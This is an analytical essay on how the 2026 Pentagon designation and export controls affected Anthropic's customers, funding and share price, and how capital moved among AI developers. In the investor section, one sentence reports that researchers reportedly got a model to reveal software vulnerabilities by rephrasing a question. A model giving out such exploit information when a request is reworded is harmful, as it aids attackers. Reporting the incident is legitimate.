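Newspaper indices and elections measure uncertainty for a whole country. *Firm-Level Political Risk* (Hassan, Hollander and colleagues, 2019) measures it for individual companies, using 178,173 earnings calls in which managers discussed results and answered analysts' questions. The calls were held by 7,357 companies listed in the United States. The researchers compared a politics textbook and political news with non-political texts to find two-word phrases typical of politics, such as "the constitution". They counted how often these phrases came up alongside words for risk or uncertainty, and divided the count by the length of the call.

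Hassan and colleagues found that changes affecting all companies at once accounted for 0.8% of the variation in political risk, and changes affecting whole industries for 7.5%. The other 91.7% was specific to individual companies. They acknowledge that some of this is measurement error. But a company's political risk was still linked to its behaviour when they compared companies in the same industry at the same time, which would be unlikely if the differences were only noise.

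When a company's political risk was one standard deviation higher, its employment growth was 0.77 percentage points lower, and it cut its planned capital spending for the next year by 0.34 percentage points. Both differences are large compared with the sample averages. Its actual investment rate was only 0.16 percentage points lower, or 1.4% of the average rate. The researchers do not claim that political risk caused these changes. They checked whether companies were simply blaming politicians for bad results and found no evidence of it.

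These results make the retaliation argument more plausible, because political risk can differ between direct competitors. Hassan and colleagues suggest that companies may worry less about politics in general than about drawing regulators' attention to themselves. But the results don't show that careful companies attract more of this risk. In one example, a rule on mercury from coal furnaces affected only a few power companies because of the equipment they owned.

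The study also found that a one-standard-deviation increase in political risk was associated with 18.6% more spending on lobbying and 8.7% more in political donations. Companies also became more likely to give similar amounts to both parties. Larger companies did most of the donating, while smaller ones cut jobs more sharply. A large AI developer alarmed by Anthropic's treatment could therefore try to protect itself through lobbying and donations without changing its safety commitments.

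### Europe's privacy law

The European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in April 2016 and began enforcing it in May 2018. In between, companies knew what the law said but not how regulators would apply it. If investors had mainly been waiting to find out, the number of deals should have fallen in those two years and risen once enforcement began.

Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021), in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment*, compared venture funding in the EU, the United States and the rest of the world. They found that the GDPR had much smaller effects between its adoption and the start of enforcement than afterwards. Once enforcement began, the number of monthly deals in the EU fell by 26.1% relative to the United States, according to *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021),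 a summary by the journal's publisher, INFORMS. Deals for companies that relied heavily on data fell by about 31%, and early-stage deals by 34%.

This timing suggests that the cost of complying mattered more than uncertainty about a future law. But some uncertainty remained after May 2018, because national regulators could enforce the law differently and companies did not know which ways of complying regulators would accept. The researchers name this uncertainty, along with higher costs, as a possible reason for the fall. Some of the effect faded after the first six months, which is consistent with investors learning how regulators behaved.

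NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025) describes a later study, by the same researchers and a fourth colleague, of 97,717 deals from 2014 to 2019. After enforcement began, the number of EU deals led by American investors fell by 21% relative to US deals, and the amount they invested fell by 13%. European investors did not significantly reduce their investment in EU companies. American investors also joined more deals as minor partners to Europeans, who knew the local regulators better.

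Higher compliance costs would have made European companies less attractive to investors everywhere. The difference between American and European investors is therefore a sign that uncertainty mattered too, especially to people far from the regulator. If Washington's treatment of AI companies becomes hard to predict, foreign funds may hold back first, while American investors with contacts in the administration may see less reason to.

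### Shared risk and risk tied to caution

A developer's political risk has several sources, which a simple sum can separate:

political risk = risk shared by all developers + (caution × penalty on caution) + risk from its other characteristics

If cautious developers are no more likely than others to face political retaliation, investors who want to avoid political risk may invest less in AI altogether, but they have no reason to prefer a less cautious developer.

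The table uses the same invented industry as before, now with $100 billion of capital. A, B and C hold 40%, 40% and 20% of the capital and have caution scores of 8, 5 and 2.

| What investors do | Total funding | Average caution |
|---|---|---|
| Keep funding as it was | $100 billion | 5.60 |
| Cut every developer's funding by 10% | $90 billion | 5.60 |
| Cut only A's by 10% and take the money out of AI | $96 billion | 5.50 |
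| Cut only A's by 10% and give the money to B and C in proportion to their size | $100 billion | 5.44 |
| Cut only C's by 10%, because it has the smallest cash reserves | $98 billion | 5.67 |

A cut that falls equally on every developer reduces total funding the most but doesn't change average caution. The cuts aimed at A lower average caution, even though they reduce total funding less or not at all.

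The last row shows why a shared risk may have unequal effects. All three developers might face the same uncertain rule, but C, which has the least cash, would find it hardest to keep investing. Average caution rises here only because C is also the least cautious, and it would fall if the developer with the least cash were the most cautious. Similarly, the European privacy law applied to every company that handled Europeans' data, but new companies lost more funding than established ones.

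Risk from a developer's other characteristics can also look like a penalty on caution. For example, cautious developers may tend to have worse relations with the administration. A cautious developer could then remove the risk by improving those relations, which would not work if officials objected to the caution itself.

### Two readings of the 2026 measures

Many critics of the designation argued that it threatened the whole American industry. Dean Ball is one of the best-known, partly because he had worked on AI policy for the same administration. A Hoover Institution (2026) interview introduced him as the main staff drafter of the administration's AI Action Plan. He is now a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. In a post that the foundation quotes, he warned that the designation would cost Anthropic business and give investors "huge skepticism about whether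 the company is worth funding".

Those words concern only Anthropic, but the foundation also claims that the designation would increase regulatory risk across the industry and could greatly reduce investment in US frontier developers. Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, also warned that the designation could "chill innovation". Both groups were campaigning against the measure, and neither statement includes an estimate of how much investment would be lost.

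The June export controls on two Anthropic models are a better argument that developers share the risk, because a government could restrict any developer's most capable models in the same way. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank, told Axios in *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* that customers would now expect Washington to cut off future OpenAI and Google models too. He thought this favoured open models, which users can run themselves. Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank warned that the controls would be bad for US technology companies if they were more than temporary. The controls did end, which reduces their lasting effect but doesn't rule out another round.

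A risk that is the same for every American developer still favours their foreign rivals. Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, cites Ball's point that Washington had not designated any Chinese AI company a supply chain risk. She argues that the regulatory risk to American defence contractors of using American AI had therefore risen relative to Chinese alternatives. Quartz makes a similar point about capital, noting that sovereign funds from the Middle East, Norway and Japan invest in the United States partly because they expect to be able to sell their holdings under predictable rules. Whether a shared American risk makes AI development less cautious worldwide depends on who gains the money and customers that American developers lose.

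A competing interpretation is that only developers that defy the government face a higher risk. Fortune (2026) wrote that the designation could have "devastating consequences" for Anthropic's investors, but did not suggest the same for OpenAI's. Since OpenAI got a Pentagon contract and Hegseth had offered to drop his threat if Anthropic signed, other developers could reasonably conclude that signing would keep them safe. Some of Anthropic's investors blamed its chief executive. According to Quartz, one called the dispute "an ego and diplomacy problem".

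OpenAI and Anthropic together raised $187 billion from March to May 2026. That is hard to reconcile with a severe shock to both companies, but a smaller one is possible, since both might have raised more without the dispute.

The two readings can also both be true. Hassan and colleagues found that for every percentage point that political risk rose across the economy, the typical spread in risk between companies grew by 0.79 points. Officials who are willing to use an old law in a new way make every company a possible target, but they still choose which ones to pursue.

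The D.C. Circuit's broad reading of the 2018 Act could reach most large developers, but a developer can reduce its own risk by accepting the Pentagon's terms, and perhaps by staying on good terms with the administration. In a post quoted in *Anthropic Officially, Arbitrarily and Capriciously Designated a Supply Chain Risk*, Ball warned against describing the formal designation as a retreat, even though it was much narrower than Hegseth's original threat, because he feared that officials might take further action to avoid looking weak. A developer that refuses officials' demands therefore has to consider how they might react as well as what the law allows.

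The defiance reading fits the designation better, while the shared-risk reading fits the export controls better. Defiance only partly overlaps with caution, since the Pentagon was not objecting to commitments about how models are developed. Investors who understand this have a reason to avoid developers that restrict how the government uses their models, but not developers that test their models for longer.

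### Rivalry and the scale of AI spending

The developer in the data centre example had no competitors to take the opportunity while it waited, so waiting would have been better even if the government had taken eleven years to choose a rule. In frontier AI, a rival would have taken the customers long before then. If the chance of losing the whole opportunity during a one-year delay is more than about 63%, the developer should build at once.

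Grenadier (2002), in *Option Exercise Games*, analysed how competition affects the value of waiting to invest, using a model where companies choose their investments in response to one another. The usual theory predicts that a company will wait until a project is worth far more than it costs. Grenadier found that competition "drastically erodes" the value of waiting, so companies invest when they expect to do little better than break even. Competition may erode less of that value in an industry with only a few large developers. It can even lengthen delays if companies can learn enough from a rival's mistakes that they prefer to go second.

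AI spending in 2026 looks more like a race to invest first. Axios reported that AI developers and the largest data centre companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic alone had committed roughly $800 billion to computing when it filed its prospectus, while its case was still before the courts, though it may have made some of those commitments before the dispute. This spending is consistent with Grenadier's explanation that rivalry removes most of the value of waiting. It does not prove that explanation, because the spending would also make sense if developers expected profits so high that political risk hardly mattered.

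Competition makes uncertainty less of a deterrent to investment when all developers share it, but it makes a penalty on one company more damaging. If companies invest when they expect to do little better than break even, a small extra cost can turn a worthwhile project into a loss. When every developer bears that cost, some build less, and the resulting shortage lets the others charge more. When only one developer bears it, its rivals have no reason to build less, so prices don't rise and the punished developer has to absorb the cost.

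Customers and investors can also wait out regulatory uncertainty when a developer can't. A business that is unsure whether Washington will restrict Claude can use a rival's model for a year and lose little if the two are about equally good. Axios reported that businesses were already reluctant to commit to one AI company in case a competitor released something better, and that possible regulation could now be another reason. An investor can put this year's money into OpenAI and reconsider Anthropic later, although Anthropic's shares may cost more by then. The uncertainty might determine who is willing to pay for Anthropic's work even if it hardly affects how fast the company builds.

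## How customers and investors treated Anthropic after the measures

When Anthropic sued the government in March 2026, Krishna Rao, its chief financial officer, estimated under oath that the measures "could reduce Anthropic's 2026 revenue by multiple billions of dollars". By November the company's quarterly sales had more than tripled and its valuation had almost quadrupled. This doesn't prove Rao wrong, because both might have risen further without the dispute. But such fast growth makes it harder to believe that the damage was very large.

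### The losses Anthropic claimed in court

The Pentagon was a small customer. *Anthropic’s investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff* (Mathews, 2026) cites a Bloomberg estimate that the Pentagon's contract, worth about $200 million, came to roughly 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue. The contract ran for two years, so the yearly share was closer to 0.5%. A loss of billions would have had to come almost entirely from other customers.

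The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, printed the main passages of the executives' statements. Thiyagu Ramasamy, the head of public sector business, expected Anthropic to lose more than $150 million a year from existing and anticipated Pentagon contracts. The company had expected more than $500 million of recurring public sector revenue in 2026 and had projected that this business would grow to several billion dollars within five years. Ramasamy warned that most or all of the 2026 revenue could disappear if defence contractors cut ties with Anthropic. Rao thought the company could lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other companies that depend on the Pentagon.

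Paul Smith, Anthropic's chief commercial officer, said one partner had already replaced Claude with a rival's model in a project for the Food and Drug Administration, which cost Anthropic more than $100 million in expected sales. He said the dispute had also disrupted negotiations with financial institutions worth about $180 million. One customer had paused a $15 million contract, and a financial technology company had halved a $10 million one, blaming the "situation" with the Pentagon. More than 100 business customers had asked Anthropic what associating with it might mean for them.

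Smith's examples add up to about $300 million, and some of those negotiations may have succeeded later. Rao reached a much higher figure by estimating how likely each customer was to accept Hegseth's view of the measures, the broadest one, that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Judge Lin suspended that ban on 26 March, so it didn't last long enough for Anthropic's later sales to show whether Rao's forecast was right.

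The executives also had a reason to emphasise the worst outcomes, because to get a quick suspension Anthropic had to persuade the judge that it faced harm a later payment could not repair. Smith's examples are better evidence than Rao's total because they describe particular contracts, with amounts that Anthropic would have had to defend if the government had challenged them.

### Sales to the public and to businesses

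In the days after the Pentagon announced its deal with OpenAI, Claude became the most downloaded app in both Apple's and Android's app stores, according to Mathews. Anthropic said that more people signed up on Monday 2 March than on any previous day. Because the app is free to download, these figures are better evidence of public goodwill than of income.

Ramp, a company that businesses use to manage their spending, has the best monthly figures on paying customers. Each month it checks which of the businesses using it made any payment to an AI company, by card or invoice. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) puts the sample at more than 85,000 US businesses.

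| Month in 2026 | Businesses paying Anthropic | Businesses paying OpenAI | Anthropic's gain since the month before, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 24.4% | about 35% | 4.9 |
| March | 30.6% | 35.2% | 6.3 |
| April | 34.4% | 32.3% | 3.8 |
| October | 44.8% | 40.6% | 1.1 |

Anthropic's rise began well before the dispute. Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?* reports that only one in 25 businesses had been paying the company a year earlier. February's gain was its largest up to then, and Hegseth didn't announce the designation until the last working day of that month. If Anthropic had kept gaining 4.9 points a month, 34.2% of businesses would have been paying it in April. The actual share was 34.4%, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption*.

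By this comparison, the dispute hardly changed the number of businesses that paid Anthropic. March was better than February and April was worse, so sympathy for the company may have led some businesses to buy earlier than they otherwise would have. But the result depends on the assumed trend. April shows a loss if growth would have kept accelerating without the dispute, and both March and April show a gain if February was a lucky month.

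Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?* went further and concluded from the March figures that businesses had "shrugged it off". This may be true of ordinary businesses, but Ramp's method would miss many of the losses that Rao feared. Ramp counts each business once, whether it spends twenty dollars or twenty million. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026), a monthly letter by Ramp's lead economist, estimates that 1% of businesses supply 80% of the revenue that goes to OpenAI and Anthropic. If 100 worried customers had all been in Ramp's sample and all left, Anthropic's share would have fallen by only 0.12 percentage points. A business that paid in early March and cancelled the next day would also still have counted as a customer for that month.

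Ramp's sample also isn't typical of American business. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) presents Ramp's figures as describing "all businesses", but they cover only Ramp's own customers. Claude is especially popular with start-ups, and in March 66% of the venture-backed businesses in the sample paid Anthropic, more than twice the overall rate. An OpenAI spokesperson disputed the data, telling Axios that customers don't pay for OpenAI's largest projects with a credit card. Ramp counts invoices too, but large defence contractors probably don't buy their AI through it, so its figures can't show how many of them left.

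Anthropic's revenue, which includes sales to customers of every size, grew through the first three quarters of 2026. *Anthropic's S-1*, a summary of public reporting published by the private-share marketplace Augment, gives $4.8 billion for the first quarter. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, gives $16.2 billion for the first half, which leaves $11.4 billion for the second quarter. The nine-month total of $33.24 billion then implies about $17 billion for the third. Revenue for all of 2025 was $4.6 billion.

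Growth this fast could hide a loss as large as the one Rao described. If the measures cost Anthropic $3 billion in revenue, spread evenly from March to December, the loss would be about $0.9 billion a quarter. Without them, revenue would have been about $5.1 billion in the first quarter, when only March was affected, and $12.3 billion in the second. That is growth of about 141% instead of 138%, and nobody could have forecast sales precisely enough to notice the difference.

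One customer, the Pentagon, had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models by mid-June, according to Roytburg (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*.

Other customers suffered a more direct interruption that month, when the Commerce Department restricted exports of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic switched both models off for everyone to ensure compliance. This disrupted even businesses that had ignored the Pentagon dispute. The restrictions soon ended, and revenue still grew by about half in the third quarter, though much more slowly than in the spring.

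It is hard to tell how much of that slowdown was political. Kharazian attributes it to falling prices and weak demand outside software engineering, which would have slowed growth even without the dispute. In October, Ramp's customers spent 0.5% more on Anthropic's models than in September and 2.1% more on OpenAI's. The difference in growth is small and appeared eight months after the designation, so it is weak evidence about the dispute's effect.

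### What investors said and did in March

Investors had reason to worry before any customer left. Axios's *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) appeared on the first working day after the announcement, when many people still took Hegseth's wider ban at face value.

The six investors Mathews interviewed that week disagreed about whether Anthropic was right and how much the quarrel would hurt the company. J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds respected its position on surveillance and autonomous weapons but was disappointed that the argument had become public. He expected little harm because it was "really just one contract". Jacques Tohme of Amerocap disagreed with the company's stance. Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital thought the affair would help Anthropic, saying "Contracts lost but millions of supporters won." He also said Amodei had done the right thing even if the company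 lost by it.

Some investors had backed Anthropic partly because it was cautious, so they were unlikely to leave when it acted cautiously. Mathews notes that many early investors had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and that the company had many European backers with less sympathy for the Pentagon. A developer whose investors had not considered safety might have faced more pressure to sign.

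Anthropic's largest investors had more to lose by taking sides. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, declined to support Anthropic when the dispute came up in a meeting with Hegseth, according to Semafor's *Anthropic’s investors don’t have its back in its fight with the Pentagon*. Others said nothing in public, but their silence is poor evidence that they had lost faith in the company. One told Semafor that speaking up might make matters worse, and another said that Anthropic had asked investors to keep quiet. Two venture firms, Lightspeed and Iconiq, contacted other investors to look for a way out of the dispute.

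Amazon may later have added to Anthropic's difficulties without intending to sell its stake. Roytburg cites media reports that Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to reveal software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question, and that Amazon told the White House, leading to the June export controls. Amazon had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic and committed up to $25 billion more, but it also sells rival models and develops its own. It may simply have been alarmed by what its researchers found, and some reports suggest that it told Anthropic before it told the White House.

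Investors close to the administration would have had the clearest political reason to avoid Anthropic. One is 1789 Capital, a Florida venture firm where the president's son Donald Trump Jr. is a partner. Raskin, a Democratic congressman, wrote to the firm in August about its ties to the government and described its political message as "anti-woke" (Raskin, 2026). A report that 1789 Capital refused to fund Anthropic on political grounds remains unconfirmed.

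Even a confirmed refusal would not show that Anthropic had lost money. If other investors want more shares than the company is selling, they buy whatever one firm declines and the price hardly changes. Political refusals raise a company's cost of capital only when so many investors refuse that the company has to lower its price to attract less enthusiastic buyers.

### What an event study could show

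An event study needs a price from just before and just after the news. Anthropic had no share price in February 2026, but traders could bet on its value through a contract on the website Ventuals. The contract had no expiry date and was meant to track Anthropic's valuation until the company went public.

According to *Mantic Monday*, a March 2026 blog post on prediction markets, this contract valued Anthropic at about $550 billion before the designation and $475 billion just after it, a fall of 14%. Within a day or two it had returned to $550 billion, and the post concluded that there had been no effect.

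This is the closest thing to a direct measure of the announcement's cost, but the result depends on the length of the period studied. A study that stopped after a few hours would report a loss of $75 billion, while one that ran until the middle of the next week would report none. The longer period is better if the first traders panicked, but it also includes the effects of other news. OpenAI signed its Pentagon deal within hours of the announcement, and by Monday the public was downloading Claude in record numbers. Gains from the publicity may have offset a real loss from the designation.

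Traders had also been expecting bad news since Hegseth's ultimatum on 24 February, and an event study measures only the effect of the unexpected part of the news. If they thought a designation was 60% likely and would cost Anthropic $50 billion, they would already have taken $30 billion off the price, and the announcement would have removed only the remaining $20 billion. It is also unclear how well the contract reflected the views of people investing billions, who could study the company's accounts.

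The share prices of Anthropic's listed backers are a poor guide to how investors reacted. Bloomberg Government's report of the designation, *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026), appeared about an hour and a half after the New York exchanges had closed for the weekend, so by the time they reopened, investors had two more days of news to react to. The effect on a backer's shares would also be tiny. If a company worth $2 trillion owned 15% of Anthropic, a $75 billion fall in Anthropic's value would cost it about $11 billion, or 0.6% of its own value. Large companies' shares often move by more than that in a day for no obvious reason.

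Prices from private sales of Anthropic's shares are hard to interpret. These sales happen irregularly and the parties rarely publish the terms, so a low price may reflect a seller in a hurry or restrictions on the shares. One of the investors Mathews interviewed had recently sold their whole stake privately.

Anthropic has had a public share price since 19 November 2026, and researchers could use it to study the next court ruling, but they would struggle to detect a modest effect. If the shares typically move by 6% a day for other reasons, a one-day change has to exceed about 12% to stand out from chance by the usual statistical standard. At early December's price, 12% of the company was worth about $260 billion, so the loss of about $50 billion in the example of a three-year political risk would be far too small to detect. Averaging the price changes after four rulings would halve the threshold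 to 6%, which is still too high to detect a loss of that size.

### Funding from February to the October prospectus

Funding rounds can't isolate the effect of a single announcement, but they show what informed investors paid for shares in Anthropic after weighing everything they knew. Investors expect more from a company with higher sales, so it helps to compare each valuation with Anthropic's revenue at the time.

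| When investors bought | Valuation | Revenue in the quarter shown, multiplied by four | Valuation as a multiple of that revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026, before the designation | $380 billion | $19 billion (first quarter) | 20 |
| May 2026 | $965 billion | $46 billion (second quarter) | 21 |
| November 2026, at the offering price | $1,500 billion | $68 billion (third quarter) | 22 |

Investors paid about the same for each dollar of Anthropic's sales after the designation as before it. In the earlier example of a company growing at 7%, a permanent loss averaging 1% a year reduced its value by a sixth. The same reduction would have lowered Anthropic's price-to-sales multiple from 20 to below 17. Rao had told the court that the government's actions would make raising funds more expensive, but this comparison gives no sign that they did.

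The comparison is rough. Investors may have become more optimistic about AI in general, which would have raised the multiple and hidden a political discount. Sales were still growing at the time of the November offering. If Anthropic was by then taking in $20 billion a quarter, investors paid less than 19 times its yearly sales, not 22. Growth had also slowed since the spring, which would lower the multiple without any political cause. Still, a government threat that investors regarded as serious and lasting should have had a clearer effect by May, when Anthropic raised $65 billion and the courts had only partly restrained the government.

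Anthropic had already filed confidentially to go public when the export controls were imposed in June. Roytburg asked whether its valuation of nearly $1 trillion accounted for the government's ability to switch off its best product overnight. Hegseth boasted that the Pentagon had thrown the company out "forever", but David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, told Roytburg that the two sides would make up within 48 hours and quarrel again six weeks later. If he is right, investors should expect repeated interruptions but not a permanent ban. Anthropic went ahead with its plans to list.

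Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October. About 94 of its roughly 300 pages concern risks, according to Nolan. These include the Pentagon case, a possible return of the export controls, an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission, the White House's system for reviewing models before release, and the chance that antitrust officials would examine Anthropic's deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom. The company warned that customers might demand extra protection in their contracts because of the Pentagon dispute. According to Axios, as quoted by Stanciuc, it also warned that regulators might take action against it that similar rivals would not face. It nevertheless said it expected to keep spending money and speaking out on AI policy.

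Anthropic was much vaguer about its losses in the prospectus than it had been in court. Rao had spoken of billions in March, but the company now wrote that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" because of the government's actions. By then it had more than seven months of sales figures since the designation. A company risks being sued by shareholders if it describes a large loss as merely possible when it knows the loss has already happened. The wording therefore suggests that Anthropic had not identified a loss of billions by October, though it may have been unable to measure one, since customers who never called would not appear in its records.

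### The share offering and trading since

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, above the range it had expected, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) gives the proceeds as first announced, $81.3 billion. The total rose to $93.5 billion after the banks running the sale used their right to buy more shares.

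The seven chip and cloud companies that bought another $26 billion of stock paid the same $83, according to Anthropic. Google and Microsoft were among them, although both do business with the US government. The purchases are good evidence that large suppliers no longer expected Hegseth to enforce his wider ban, but weaker evidence that the stock was worth that price, because these companies also profit from selling to Anthropic.

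The offering still fell short of the $2 trillion valuation that observers had once expected, as Tangermann (2026) points out in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*. He lists several reasons unrelated to the Pentagon. Investors were uneasy about AI companies' debts and spending, a scandal had just hit Nvidia, and politicians who had campaigned against data centres were about to take control of Congress. Hegseth's retaliation therefore does not explain the whole shortfall.

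On the first day the shares rose by as much as 34% and closed at just over $97, up 17%, while the main US share indexes fell to seven-month lows. Companies and their banks often set an offering price low enough to leave buyers a profit, so the first-day rise doesn't mean that investors had stopped worrying about politics.

Trading has been erratic since then. The shares fell more than 10% on the second day as investors sold AI companies generally, according to Dina (2026) in *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*. Faridi (2026) reported in *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* that they closed at $81.91 on 24 November, below the offering price. They then jumped about 16% on 30 November alone, to $106.45, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). By 3 December they were at $119.68, according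 to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026). At that price Anthropic was worth about $2.2 trillion.

A rise of 46% in nine days is far too large to be explained by investors changing their minds about a defence contract. Reuters' *Anthropic’s Post-Debut Stumble Delivers Reality Check for AI Trade* (2026) describes the shares as a proxy for the whole AI boom, so investors may buy or sell them because of news about chips, data centres or a rival's model. The German report *IPO-Absturz vergessen* (2026) notes that Anthropic is about to join the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies, and funds that copy the index will then have to buy the shares whatever they think of the company or its politics.

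### Why a loss might not have shown

Strong demand for Anthropic's products may have hidden a real loss. Its sales were rising steeply before the dispute, and in early 2026 it had more demand than it could serve. Ramp reported that every plan had usage limits because Anthropic lacked the computing capacity to sell more. A company that is turning customers away can replace one who leaves with one who has been waiting, so losing a $10 million contract costs it little revenue that year, although it may have to accept a lower price or a less reliable customer. If this explanation is right, the same treatment would have visibly hurt a developer with spare capacity and an ordinary product. It might also hurt Anthropic once the company has enough chips to serve everyone who wants to buy.

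The courts also limited the harm, but their rulings can't explain Anthropic's gain in March, the largest Ramp recorded that spring, because Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings remained formally in force until 26 March. Most businesses had no military contracts, and those that did may have doubted that the ban was legal. Lin's order probably mattered most to defence contractors, whom Ramp's figures cover least well. Records of their spending before and after the order would be much better evidence of its effect. If they cut their purchases of Claude in early March and resumed them in April, then the order restored those sales.

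Investors may have expected the hostility to pass. The earlier calculations showed that a risk lasting only three years costs a fast-growing company very little, so investors could take the government's anger seriously and still pay almost the full price. The November elections gave them another reason for optimism, because Democrats will control both chambers of Congress in 2027. Kharazian noted that after the vote investors marked down SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business, because of Musk's relationship with the Trump administration. He thought they had overreacted, but if they expect Musk's political advantage to fade, they may expect the hostility toward Anthropic to fade too.

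However, investors could not count on Democrats to treat Anthropic better. Senator Elizabeth Warren had written to Amodei in October that the offering might bring risk into the financial system. The new Congress also will not control the Pentagon's purchasing. And investors had less reason to expect the quarrel to end after the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation in September than in March, when the two sides had nearly reached a deal. Yet they paid more for each dollar of sales in November than in February, or only slightly less if sales had kept growing. Either they still expected the hostility to pass, or they thought it hardly mattered to a company whose business was overwhelmingly commercial.

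Anthropic's defiance may have attracted customers who made up for those it lost. Ramp's economist suggested that Claude had become "cool", citing the singer Katy Perry and Senator Brian Schatz, who both started using it after the backlash against OpenAI's Pentagon deal. Claude was winning customers even though OpenAI's rival programming tool was cheaper and about as good, which is consistent with some buyers caring about more than price and performance. But Anthropic was already winning customers before the Pentagon announced anything. If February's pace is a fair baseline, defiance added at most 1.4 percentage points to Anthropic's share of the businesses in Ramp's sample in March, or about 1,200 businesses, and slower growth in April cancelled this out.

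The benefit also depended on the contrast with OpenAI. Customers who disliked the Pentagon's demands could reward the one large developer that had publicly refused them. If every developer had refused, none would have gained an advantage, and a second company that refused now might get less attention than Anthropic did. A government could also punish a company in ways that attract less sympathy and publicity, such as delaying permits for its data centres.

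These explanations lead to different predictions for the next developer that defies a government. If strong products or scarce computing capacity protected Anthropic, a weaker company can expect real losses. If the courts did, protection depends on having the money to sue and finding a judge who will act within weeks. The sales and funding figures are hard to reconcile with the collapse that many people feared in early March, but Anthropic could still have lost a few per cent of its value. At its November valuation, 3% was $45 billion, more than the company had raised in its February funding round.

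## Which AI developers the money went to

Investors paid about as much for each dollar of Anthropic's sales after the designation as before it. Its rivals could still have gained more than Anthropic, and the argument about retaliation holds only if they did. Testing this requires looking at how investors divided their money across the whole industry.

### Funding before and after March 2026

Three developers took most of the outside money that went into frontier AI in 2025 and 2026. The table covers their main sales of new shares and leaves out loans.

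| Developer | January 2025 to February 2026 | March to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $40 billion | $122 billion |
| Anthropic | $46.5 billion | $182.6 billion |
| xAI, later part of SpaceX | $25 billion | $85.7 billion |
| Total | $111.5 billion | $390.3 billion |

OpenAI's earlier figure is a single round from March 2025, which valued the company at $300 billion, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Closes $122B Raise at $852B Value as AI Capex Surge Accelerates* (2026). Anthropic announced rounds of $3.5 billion and $13 billion in 2025 and one of $30 billion in February 2026. Its later figure combines the $65 billion it raised in May with the proceeds of its November offering. The public paid $93.5 billion in that offering, of which $91.6 billion went to Anthropic and the rest to existing shareholders who were selling shares. Chip and cloud companies paid Anthropic another $26.0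 billion.

xAI is Elon Musk's AI company and makes the Grok models. It sold about $5 billion of shares in mid-2025 and announced a $20 billion round in January 2026. SpaceX bought it the following month, as Bloomberg's *SpaceX Shares Close 19% Higher After Historic $75 Billion IPO* (2026) reported, so anyone who wanted to fund Musk's AI work after that had to buy into a rocket company. The $75 billion that SpaceX first raised in June grew to $85.7 billion once its banks had used their right to buy more shares, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026).

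On these figures, Anthropic's share of the new money rose from 42% to 47%, OpenAI's fell from 36% to 31%, and Musk's companies stayed at 22%. Together they raised about $8 billion a month in the first period and $43 billion a month in the second. If the dispute made investors wary of American AI developers in general, other reasons to invest far outweighed their wariness.

OpenAI's $122 billion round is hard to place on either side of the dividing line. It closed on 31 March, but OpenAI had announced $110 billion of it on 27 February, according to investingLive (2026), the same day Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank agreed to invest that $110 billion after months of talks. They may have followed the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic in the news, but they negotiated before the designation, so they can't have been responding to it.

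That leaves $12 billion that investors could have moved to OpenAI's round because of the designation. Even if all of it would otherwise have gone into Anthropic's shares, Anthropic's loss would equal only about 3% of the money the three developers raised from March to November.

### Smaller developers and those that pay their own way

The other developers that sell shares are far smaller. Mistral, the leading European developer, raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, with the Dutch chip equipment maker ASML as its main investor. In January 2026 the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax each raised just over $500 million by listing in Hong Kong. DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese laboratory, grew out of a hedge fund that paid for its early models.

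Google and Meta also build frontier models, but they fit poorly into a study of where investors send money because they pay for AI mainly out of advertising profits. When they borrow to build data centres, lenders judge them by those profits rather than the prospects of one model. An investor who dislikes Google's safety policies can sell their shares to someone else, but this doesn't change Google's AI budget. A government that wanted to cut off funding for Google's AI laboratory would have to damage the company's advertising business.

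Adding them would also mean guessing how much of their spending goes to frontier models, since the same data centres run search, social networks and, in Google's case, other companies' software. Google was among the buyers of Anthropic's shares in November, so some of its money would be counted twice. The same problems apply to Alibaba, which funds its Qwen models from a large shopping and cloud business. The argument about capital moving to rivals therefore covers only part of the industry and leaves out some of its richest companies.

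### Choosing a measure of caution

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the most widely used ratings of AI developers' safety practices. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts read evidence on 37 indicators and graded nine companies in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. The index converts the grades to numbers on the American university scale, where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0, and averages a company's six area grades to get its overall score.

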